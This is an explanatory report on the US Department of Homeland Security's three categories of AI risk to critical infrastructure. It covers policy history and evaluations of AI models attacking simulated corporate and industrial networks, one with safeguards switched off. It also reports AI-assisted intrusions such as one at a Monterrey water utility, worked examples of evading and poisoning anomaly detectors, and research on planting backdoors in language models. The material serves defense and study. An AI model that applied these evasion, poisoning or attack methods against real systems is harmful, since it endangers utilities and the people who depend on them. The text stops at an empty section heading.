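# The US Department of Homeland Security's categories of AI risk to critical infrastructure

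## Where the three categories came from and how they divide risk

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published guidelines on the risks that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks. The guidelines sort these risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, led the work. DHS released the guidelines together with findings from a companion report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

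The guidelines address owners and operators, meaning the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. CISA first wrote down the categories a few months before the guidelines, to help federal agencies that had 90 days to file a report.

### Critical infrastructure and the agencies responsible for it

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition depends on the severity of the consequences, and officials have found it hard to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), DHS's early database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including local petting zoos and water parks. The importance of some assets becomes clear only when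 they fail. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan put the whole gas distribution system at risk of collapse. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats, and automakers had to halt production for a time.

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. In each sector, a federal agency called the sector risk management agency leads the work on risk, and in three sectors two agencies share that role. The assignments below follow National Security Memorandum 22, which the White House issued on April 30, 2024, and the descriptions draw on work by the Congressional Research Service.

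| Sector | What it covers | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Making, storing and moving chemicals | DHS |
| Commercial facilities | Venues for business, shopping, recreation and lodging | DHS |
| Communications | Wired, wireless and satellite networks | DHS |
| Critical manufacturing | Processed raw materials and specialized parts for other industries | DHS |
| Dams | Dams, levees, navigation locks and canals | DHS |
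| Defense industrial base | Design, manufacture and upkeep of military systems | Defense |
| Emergency services | Fire, rescue, emergency medicine and law enforcement | DHS |
| Energy | Electricity, oil and natural gas | Energy |
| Financial services | Investment, credit and insurance | Treasury |
| Food and agriculture | Growing, processing, distributing and serving food | Agriculture; Health and Human Services |
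| Government services and facilities | Buildings and other assets of government at every level | DHS; General Services Administration |
| Healthcare and public health | Care, medical research, medicines and supplies | Health and Human Services |
| Information technology | Hardware, software, services and the internet | DHS |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Power and research reactors, fuel plants, transport and disposal | DHS |
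| Transportation systems | Aviation, shipping, rail, pipelines, roads and transit | DHS; Transportation |
| Water and wastewater systems | Drinking water and sewage treatment | Environmental Protection Agency |

That makes nine agencies in all. DHS leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors through CISA, which Congress created in 2018 from an older DHS directorate. CISA is also the national coordinator for all sixteen.

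CISA has limited power over the owners of critical infrastructure. It can direct federal agencies to fix flaws in their own computer systems, but much critical infrastructure is privately owned, and CISA mostly advises those owners, shares information with them and offers them free services such as vulnerability scans. Since the late 1990s the federal government has generally preferred voluntary partnership to regulation in this field, on the understanding that owners are ultimately responsible for their own assets. DHS's decision to issue guidelines on AI fits that tradition.

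### From the executive order to the guidelines

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.3 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set deadlines for critical infrastructure. Sector risk management agencies and other agencies that regulate infrastructure had 90 days to give DHS an assessment of the potential risks of using AI in their sectors, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Each assessment had to consider how deploying AI might make systems more vulnerable to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", and what could reduce the danger. DHS had 180 days from the signing to produce guidelines for owners and operators, based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January 2023.

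*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, documents much of what followed. On November 6, 2023, CISA's National Risk Management Center held a workshop on cross-sector risks with officials from the sector agencies. CISA then sent the agencies a template for their assessments and a separate guidance document on risk categories and ways to mitigate them. GAO dates the guidance to December, but it dates the template to December in its main text and November in its notes. An agency that waited for the December guidance had two months at most, including the holidays, before the deadline of January 29, 2024. Agencies told GAO that the 90-day limit was a significant challenge.

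Both documents contained what GAO calls a preliminary set of AI risk categories, and the guidance set out the three that DHS later published. CISA drew up the categories before any agency had submitted an assessment, and most agencies told GAO that they followed the guidance and template in writing theirs. When DHS later reported that risks across the sectors fell into three types, it was partly repeating the categories CISA had given the agencies. The fit between the assessments and the categories is therefore weak evidence that the categories cover everything. The agencies had some say, since CISA says the November workshop informed the guidance, but the workshop was a one-day discussion of cross-sector risks, held before the 17 assessments were submitted.

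Agencies submitted 17 assessments in January 2024, one for each sector and one for the elections infrastructure subsector, which covers voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places. Industry contributed to them. Each sector has at least one coordinating council, a self-governing body of owners, operators and trade associations, and 17 of the 18 councils GAO asked said their agency had sought their views on AI risk. GAO withheld the names of sectors and agencies from its specific findings because the material might be sensitive, so the audit shows how many assessments had a given weakness but not which ones.

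CISA merged the assessments into a single cross-sector analysis, and DHS based the guidelines on it, working with the Department of Commerce, the sector agencies and independent regulators. The document, *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk: Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, is dated April 26, 2024, one day before the 180-day deadline. DHS released it on Monday, April 29, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) covered both the guidelines and the CBRN report, which DHS released the same day, but its headline was about the CBRN report.

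In August 2024 CISA issued agencies a revised template for the second round of assessments. The template kept the same three categories as headings. GAO had found that no first-round assessment fully evaluated the level of risk, and it judged that the new template still left gaps.

### What the sectors reported using AI for

Risk to infrastructure from an operator's own AI depends on what the operator does with it. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and together they listed more than 150 beneficial ones. CISA sorted these into ten groups:

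- **Operational awareness:** getting a clearer picture of an organization's own operations.
- **Performance optimization:** making processes more efficient, for instance in supply chains.
- **Automation of operations:** routine tasks such as data entry and report generation.
- **Event detection:** spotting changes in a system or its surroundings, such as an unusual heart rate.
- **Forecasting:** predicting trends or events from current and past data.
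- **Research and development:** work on new products, services or technologies.
- **Systems planning:** designing new systems, such as information technology networks.
- **Customer service automation:** answering common questions or processing orders.
- **Modeling and simulation:** imitating real situations, such as road traffic.
- **Physical security:** guarding a site, for instance with surveillance systems.

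Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* gives the fullest press account of the findings. The most common uses involved predictive AI, which estimates or classifies something from data, rather than generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Sectors had adopted AI mainly in functions that were already partly automated, and expected to use it in more complex operations later. Adoption was lower where outputs are more uncertain or depend on more complex logic, and DHS gave forecasting, optimization, modeling and simulation as examples. This seems slightly at odds with the finding that predictive AI was the most common kind, but presumably event detection and similar monitoring tasks account for much of the predictive use. Most assessments described adoption as rising, and DHS noted that widely available generative AI might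 change these patterns in later rounds.

The figure of 150 is not an exact count of the AI in use. When GAO checked whether an assessment had identified uses of AI, it accepted potential uses as well as actual ones, and most agencies said they lacked good data on uses and risks in their sectors. The ten groups also sort AI by purpose, which is only loosely related to danger. A tool that fills in a form and a tool whose output reaches a valve could both count as automation of operations, but only the second can flood a street. Both the figure and the groups date from January 2024, when generative AI had been in wide public use for little more than a year.

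### Voluntary guidelines and a revoked order

The guidelines were never binding; GAO says owners and operators "can follow" them. But the Biden administration intended to make at least some of them mandatory. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the national security adviser and the budget director 240 days from the completion of the guidelines to coordinate work among agencies "to develop and take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines", in whole or in part, through regulation or other means. It only encouraged independent regulators, which a president cannot command in the same way, to consider doing the same. In National Security Memorandum 22, issued one day after the guidelines came out, the White House credited voluntary approaches with real reductions in risk over the previous decade but called for minimum security requirements in every sector.

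The 240 days, counted from April 26, ended on December 22, 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The revocation ended both the instruction to turn the guidelines into rules and the yearly duty to assess AI risk, days before the second round of sector assessments was due.

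The status of the guidelines themselves is less clear. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on January 23, Trump told senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. Neither order mentions the guidelines by name. Because the guidelines are voluntary, operators such as water utilities can keep using them. The revocation changed more for federal agencies, which lost their reason to keep the guidelines current.

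The rules and institutions around the scheme have also changed. The 16 sectors were still in force in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* explains that the memorandum listing them has been under review since a presidential order of March 2025. DHS also ended the legal framework that month that had let government and industry discuss infrastructure risks in confidence. By early 2026 it was reportedly finalizing a replacement. According to news reports in the spring of 2025, CISA might also lose up to a third of its staff.

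CISA has since received conflicting signals about its role in AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* reports that a June 2026 executive order gave the agency new work on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. But in November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had no visible place in public discussions of the administration's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

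### Three definitions and two questions

GAO reports the definitions from CISA's December 2023 guidance:

- **Attacks using AI** are uses of AI to "automate, enhance, plan, or scale physical or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". GAO's example is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away sensitive information or doing something that weakens security.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems** are attacks on AI systems that support critical infrastructure, for instance by manipulating such a system so that it acts in harmful ways.
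- **Failures in AI design and implementation** are shortcomings in the way an AI system is planned, built, put in place or run, when they make the system malfunction or behave in ways that nobody intended and critical infrastructure suffers harm as a result.

The published guidelines word these categories slightly differently, judging by the definitions in SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*. The definition of attacks using AI no longer includes the verb "automate" and covers only the use of AI to enhance, plan or scale an attack. The definition of failures is broader. It now includes "unintended consequences that affect critical infrastructure operations", while the earlier version required harmful malfunctions or behavior. The later wording therefore covers an AI system that behaves exactly as its designers meant but still has consequences nobody intended.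 GAO may have paraphrased the 2023 text, so the missing verb is weak evidence of a change.

An event's category depends on whether there is an attacker and, if so, whether AI is the attacker's tool or target. DHS does not frame its definitions as these two questions, but the two are enough to separate the categories. An event with no attacker is a failure in design or implementation. If there is an attacker, the event is an attack using AI when AI is the tool, and an attack on an AI system when AI is the target. It can be both, as when an attacker uses one AI system to fool another.

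The second question also determines whose AI is at issue. In an attack using AI, the AI belongs to or serves the attacker, and the victim may own none, so even a small water utility with paper logbooks and one email account is exposed. In the other two categories, the AI is part of the infrastructure or serves it, so an operator's exposure grows as it adopts AI, and an operator that uses none largely avoids both. The executive order's wording emphasized this kind of risk, referring to the use of AI *in* the sectors and how deploying it might create weaknesses. CISA also included attacks using AI, which gave the agencies a wider question than the plainest reading of the order required. This was sensible, because an operator cannot control whether attackers use AI.

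Three simple cases, all invented, show how the sorting works.

Suppose an engineer at a water utility receives an email that seems to come from a pump supplier and asks for a login. A criminal used a language model to write the email, which matches the supplier's tone and correctly refers to the engineer's current project. This is an attack using AI because the attacker used AI as a tool, whether or not the utility has any AI of its own.

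Now suppose a treatment plant relies on an AI system to monitor its chlorine readings and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. An intruder alters the sensor feed so that the system receives normal values while the real ones drift. There is again an attacker, but this time the AI is the target, because the intruder is manipulating the data in order to manipulate the system that reads them. If the same false readings went to a plain dial on a wall, the event would be conventional sabotage and would fall outside the scheme, because no AI would be involved.

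The last case has no villain. A grid operator uses an AI model to forecast the next day's demand for electricity, known as the load, and decides from the forecast how many generators to have ready. The model learned from a run of mild winters. A hard freeze arrives, the forecast comes out far too low, and the operator is short of power by evening. With no attacker, this is a failure in design and implementation, and the question about tool or target never comes up. (Forecasting, as it happens, was among the uses that sectors reported adopting less in early 2024.)

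The forecast case would count as an attack targeting an AI system if someone had quietly corrupted the model's training data to make it underestimate winter demand, even if the model produced the same wrong number on the same evening. The categories sort events by cause, which an operator may learn last. In the control room, both versions look like a bad forecast, and the first job in either is to find more power.

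## Attacks using AI

The first category includes physical attacks by autonomous systems, compromises of supply chains, autonomous malware, social engineering and the theft of intellectual property, according to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, a law firm's summary of the DHS guidelines. DHS left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the companion report. The listed attacks fall into three subtypes: social engineering, physical attack and cyber compromise. In each subtype, AI helps the attacker at a different stage and the attacker faces different limits.

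### Social engineering

Most of the work in a convincing fraud against a utility is finding out who works there, what they are busy with and whom they trust, and then writing a message that fits. AI can do this quickly and in many languages, and it can imitate a manager's voice on the phone. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 technology assessment, mentions high-quality content for phishing and deepfakes among the things AI has made possible. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get logins or money, and deepfakes are synthetic audio, images or video that imitate real people. Criminals can now tailor messages to thousands of people, when previously they had to send generic ones to reach that many.

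Better writing helps an attacker only when the recipient would have caught a clumsier message, and someone still has to click, pay or read out a code. Utilities can also limit the damage one fooled employee can do. Some login methods do not work on a fake website, however convincing the email that led there. Requiring staff to call a supplier back on a known number before changing its bank details is a decent defense against a cloned voice. A stolen password often opens only an office account, which in a well-run plant is well separated from the systems that control the pumps.

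### Physical attack

In a physical attack, AI can help to steer a drone, recognize a target or coordinate several machines, so the attacker needs fewer trained pilots or drivers. The attacker still has to obtain each machine and get it within range of a substation or dam. AI therefore reduces costs less than it does in software attacks, because a second drone costs about as much as the first, while another thousand phishing emails cost almost nothing.

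Whether an attack counts as physical or cyber presumably depends on its means, not its result. Flooding a street by taking over the computer that runs a pump would be a cyber compromise, even though the damage is physical.

### Cyber compromise

To do that kind of damage, an intruder normally has to get into the office computers and move from there to the operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Then the intruder has to make the equipment do something harmful. AI speeds up the earlier stages most, because they consist largely of reading documentation, writing code and trying things out, and a computer usually shows at once whether an attempt has worked.

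The last stage requires knowledge of both the devices and the plant. Attackers used to have to obtain the devices or study technical manuals, as Sabin reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026), and AI shortens that study. But manuals do not describe the particular plant, and closing a valve might burst a main or do nothing, depending on the pipes, pressures and safety devices at that site. Some of this information exists only in drawings or in the engineers' memories. An intruder who guesses wrong may only trigger an automatic shutdown and alert the operators.

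GAO's two examples from 2026 both belong to the earlier stages. In February, an attacker with little skill was able to launch a widespread attack by using several commercial AI services, and reportedly compromised several devices with passwords stolen in past incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. In June, investigators found that a seemingly more capable attacker had built a laboratory for testing malware. Several AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against different security products in test environments, and reported the results. Neither incident, as GAO describes it, involved industrial equipment.

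In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of November 30, CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" of attacks run with AI agents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. An agentic offensive framework is a program in which a language model directs agents through stages of an attack. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported that five that CISA named are platforms for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a network to find its weaknesses. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way. CISA also gave no figure for infrastructure and did not say whether any of the intruders had reached operational technology.

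According to CISA, the frameworks make attacks faster and increase both the number of organizations that attackers target and the variety of routes they try, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit. The old defenses therefore still apply. However, many small operators have relied, knowingly or not, on being too unimportant to attack, and that protection weakens as attackers target more organizations.

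### What a cheaper attack changes

A simple calculation shows why. An attack pays when the probability of success times the gain exceeds the cost:

*p* × *G* > *C*

The smallest gain that makes the attack worthwhile is therefore *C* / *p*. Suppose an attempt on a utility costs $10,000 and works 1% of the time. The attacker then needs a gain of more than $1,000,000, which rules out a small town's water department because the town could not pay such a ransom. If AI cuts the cost to $200 and changes nothing else, the threshold drops to $20,000, which a small town might well be able to pay.

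The attacker can also now try 50 utilities for the $10,000 that one attempt used to cost. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk of arrest and the trouble of collecting the money, which AI does not reduce. If those accounted for half of the original $10,000, and AI cut only the other half to $200, an attempt would still cost $5,200 and the threshold would be $520,000. Small utilities would then be nearly as safe as before. How far AI extends the range of targets depends a lot on how much of an attacker's original cost was technical labor.

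An attack's chance of causing physical damage is also the product of the success rates of several steps. If an intruder gets into the office network half the time, gets from there to the control network one time in five, and then causes physical damage one time in ten, the overall rate is 1%. An AI system that made the break-in certain would only double that rate, to 2%, while one that made the final step certain would raise it to 10%. Evidence about whether AI can supply the knowledge of physical processes needed for the final step therefore matters more than further evidence that it can break into office networks.

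The calculation applies better to criminals than to states. A government that wants to frighten people in another country doesn't need a ransom, and even a small disruption may serve its purpose. Any shortage it faces is more likely to be of skilled people, and AI eases that too.

### Tests on simulated and laboratory networks

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated corporate network without human help, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network is the hardest simulation that this government research body has built. Its designers had modeled likely threats and reviewed its security, according to the abstract of the institute's full report, and they had not planted any way in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

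GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, a quarter of the $200 in the example above. The slower runs presumably cost more.

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A large bank monitors its network around the clock and might well notice a five-hour intrusion. A rural water district may have nobody watching at night, so the simulation was probably more realistic for the district. The safeguards restrain people who use the public version of a model, but they do much less to restrain someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

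In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Eight months later, OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network the institute could build. The pace of progress surprised the institute, according to an AFP story published by Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now.

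An attacker who breaches an enterprise network must still reach the industrial systems that control equipment such as pumps. Two security companies tested this later stage in the autumn. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) described work by one of them, Frenos, which had 10 models plan attacks on industrial systems. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The best US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%, and the best foreign open-weight model in 36.2%, which was higher than the second group of frontier models.

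Frenos did not name the models, which makes the spread in scores hard to interpret. Some low scores might reflect refusals to help rather than a lack of ability. The models only made plans, and Frenos gave them information about the targets that a real attacker would have had to gather. But the software guiding the models was fairly basic, and Frenos thinks a better version would have raised the scores.

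The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models carry out attacks on unfamiliar industrial systems in its isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. An earlier report, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), covered tests in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking the controllers that water utilities use.

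This is the best evidence that the last barrier is weakening. Unfamiliar equipment was supposed to stop outsiders, but it does not seem to have slowed the models much in Booz Allen's laboratory. Moving a piece of equipment is still easier than causing lasting harm with it, since a real plant has safety systems and operators who can intervene. Frenos and Booz Allen also sell security services, so they benefit commercially from alarming results.

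### Attempts on real utilities

One of the fullest public accounts of a real attempt is Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, about an intrusion at a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026, and got into the utility's office network in January. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped investigate and based its account on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan and to build tools, and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the central tool, which used publicly available techniques, and kept revising it as attempts failed. Dragos estimates that this cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

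The attacker had shown no previous interest in operational technology. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial side, recognized its purpose, and rated it an important target. A large round of automated password guessing followed but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever got into the operational technology. This was an attack using AI, rather than an AI system attacking without being told to, because a person was directing the intrusion.

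Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new capability specific to industrial systems, and said it had not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in its investigations. It said AI had made operational technology easier to notice for intruders already inside the office network. WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share information about threats, said of the case that AI-enabled attacks were "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but already made common weaknesses faster and easier to exploit.

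Cyberattacks disrupted infrastructure in the summer of 2026, though AI's role in them is uncertain. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, a cyberattack targeted the operating technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July, during the US war with Iran. By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had prompted a four-day shutdown of a British power plant, with no effect on the country's wider supply.

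On August 19, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of an "active threat" from AI-generated scripts aimed at a line of Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software.

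The agencies did not attribute the scripts to anyone, so the warning does not establish a link to the boil-water notices, although Sabin reported that this kind of device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, probably in preparation for later damage. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) describes the attacks on water systems as "months in the making", and suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for a long time before that. They may have used AI in those months, but they may not have needed it.

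Documented AI-assisted attempts on operational technology have so far produced only a failed login in Monterrey and a campaign of reconnaissance against controllers in the United States. Experts disagree about how long that will last. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance is the first half of an operation to cause damage, and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. This contradicts the older view that process knowledge is the hard part, and no public case has tested it. Dragos was less concerned, but it based its judgment on an intrusion in January. The August warning and Booz Allen's laboratory results are more recent, and although they do not refute Dragos's conclusion, they make it a weaker guide to 2027.

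### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use AI too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in a workshop on AI and infrastructure that operators have long bought commercial products that use AI to detect malicious activity. GAO reports that defenders can also use generative AI to find flaws in source code, process large amounts of network data quickly, and scan systems in a way that accounts for newly discovered weaknesses.

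In the calculation above, if a utility's defenses cut the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%, an attacker who pays $200 per attempt needs a gain of $40,000 instead of $20,000 to break even. To raise the required gain back to $1,000,000, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.02%, a fiftyfold reduction. That would be difficult with software that mostly helps people notice problems.

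Flaws in operational technology are often easier to find than to fix. A company can update an office laptop overnight, but a treatment plant may have to interrupt its service to update a controller, and Sabin points out that even testing such systems can disrupt them. A failed attack can also do harm, because some industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected traffic. If AI finds flaws in a plant's software, an attacker can start using them immediately, but the operator has to schedule and pay for repairs before it benefits.

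Small operators are also weakest in money and staff. CSET found that differences in resources, both within and between sectors, strongly affect who can adopt AI and manage its risks. Experts told GAO that cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems all hold defenders back. By October 2026, the White House, AI companies and cybersecurity organizations had started programs to lower the cost for infrastructure operators. Whether these programs reach very small utilities will matter more than the quality of the best tools.

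Most of what CISA asked operators to do in its November alert requires no AI. The agency urged them to connect fewer devices to the internet, install security updates promptly, divide networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and rehearse their response to an incident. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI promoted its own six-step approach a day after the alert. Such measures can work against AI-assisted intruders, since the attacker in Monterrey got stuck at a password and the one in GAO's February case got in because there was no second login step. Detecting intruders may be harder. CISA advised defenders to watch for bursts of high-volume activity, but a specialist at the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

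There is no accepted way to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. GAO notes that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating what generative AI can do for either side. The balance probably differs by operator, with large companies able to keep up and small utilities falling behind.

If attacks take minutes, defenders will want systems that respond without waiting for a person. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a research project on an AI agent that does this. The agent learned from 14 days of network traffic, and it uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live industrial process. A wrong decision could interrupt the service the agent is meant to protect. An intruder who understood how the agent worked might also try to provoke a wrong decision by manipulating the traffic.

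## Attacks targeting AI systems

The second DHS category, attacks targeting AI systems, would include tricking a defensive AI agent into a needless reboot. Hogan Lovells lists the subtypes as manipulation of AI algorithms or data, evasion, interruption of service, and model inversion and extraction. They differ mainly in the access they require. Some attackers need to alter the model's training data or the data it receives after training, while others only need to send the model questions and read its answers.

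### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. Take an invented anomaly detector at a water utility, a program that looks for readings unlike the normal ones. It measures how far pressure and flow are from their usual values and combines the two deviations into a score:

score = 0.6 × pressure deviation + 0.4 × flow deviation

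The alarm sounds when the score is above 1.0. An intruder tampers with a pump, which produces a pressure deviation of 1.2 and a flow deviation of 1.0. The score is 1.12, and the alarm sounds. If the intruder also alters the flow signal so that its deviation appears to be 0.6, the score drops to 0.96 and the alarm does not sound.

The attacker needs access to one sensor feed and a rough idea of the detector's weights. The attack doesn't change the detector, and the operator sees no alarm. But a pressure deviation above about 1.67 sets off the alarm even when the flow looks normal, so an attacker who controls only the flow signal has to keep the physical disturbance small.

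Real detectors use many more readings, and the laws of physics tie those readings together, which makes a crude forgery stand out. Power grid operators have long relied on this. In a simplified model, the meter readings *z* depend on the state of the grid *x*:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *H* describes the network and *e* is measurement noise. The operator's software finds the state that best fits the readings and flags them as bad if a large mismatch remains. But an attacker who knows *H* can add *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is a false shift in the state. The software then shifts its estimate by *c*, and the mismatch is no larger than before. An attacker who knows only part of the network tends to leave a large mismatch and is easier to catch.

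Machine learning might catch what this check misses. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated readings from a small test grid, half of them normal and half altered in this way. The detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.97 out of 1. They then used a search program to try many versions of *c* and keep those the detector rated least suspicious. After eight rounds, the score had fallen to 0.33. In another version of the test, where some lines had no meters and the attacker had to maintain a meaningful false shift, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks.

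The search program could read the detector's estimate of how suspicious each attempt looked, which an outsider normally could not. By contrast, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) reports that a method that easily fools image classifiers rarely worked against grid detectors, because the altered readings also had to obey the physics of the grid and pass the conventional check. The two findings are compatible because Hoque and colleagues used a method designed for grids, which searched only among physically possible readings.

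### Manipulation of algorithms or training data

An attacker who can edit a detector's settings can raise its detection threshold. Poisoning has the same effect indirectly, by corrupting the data a model learns from.

Suppose the water utility sets its alarm threshold at the mean of past scores plus three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread). With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 1.0. If contaminated data raise the standard deviation to 0.3 without changing the mean, the threshold becomes 1.3. The original reading, which scored 1.12, now passes even though no one has tampered with the live sensors. The operator again sees no alarm, but this time the detector also misses other faults and attacks that score below 1.3, until someone retrains it on clean data.

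A few bad records could hide that reading. If one record in 20 had a score of exactly 1.0, just too low to trigger the alarm, the mean would rise to 0.43 and the threshold to about 1.13. An attacker could write such records into the plant's data archive, or cause slightly unusual readings for a few weeks before the utility next retrains the detector.

Anomaly detectors differ greatly in how well they withstand poisoning. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore used as a security testbed. They added recorded attacks to the training data that was supposed to show normal operation. When these attacks equaled 1% of the normal data, the F1 scores of four of the five best detectors fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Four other detectors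 lost less than 0.07 in every test, even at 10%. But these more resistant detectors missed 29% to 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data, compared with 14% to 23% for the four that poisoning affected most. A utility that chose a detector by its score on clean data would probably pick one that is vulnerable to poisoning.

Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with clean data, so the contamination affected only what each detector learned about normal operation. If a utility's threshold data were also contaminated, as in the invented example, the results could be worse.

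A few hundred bad documents can be enough to poison a language model, even though it learns from an enormous amount of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to create a backdoor, a hidden response that would make a model write gibberish whenever it met the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

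A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing may not reveal it. Gibberish in a control room would be disruptive, but people would notice it. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model further on data that included poisoned examples, and it learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for the leading models of 2026, since 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

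### Interruption of service

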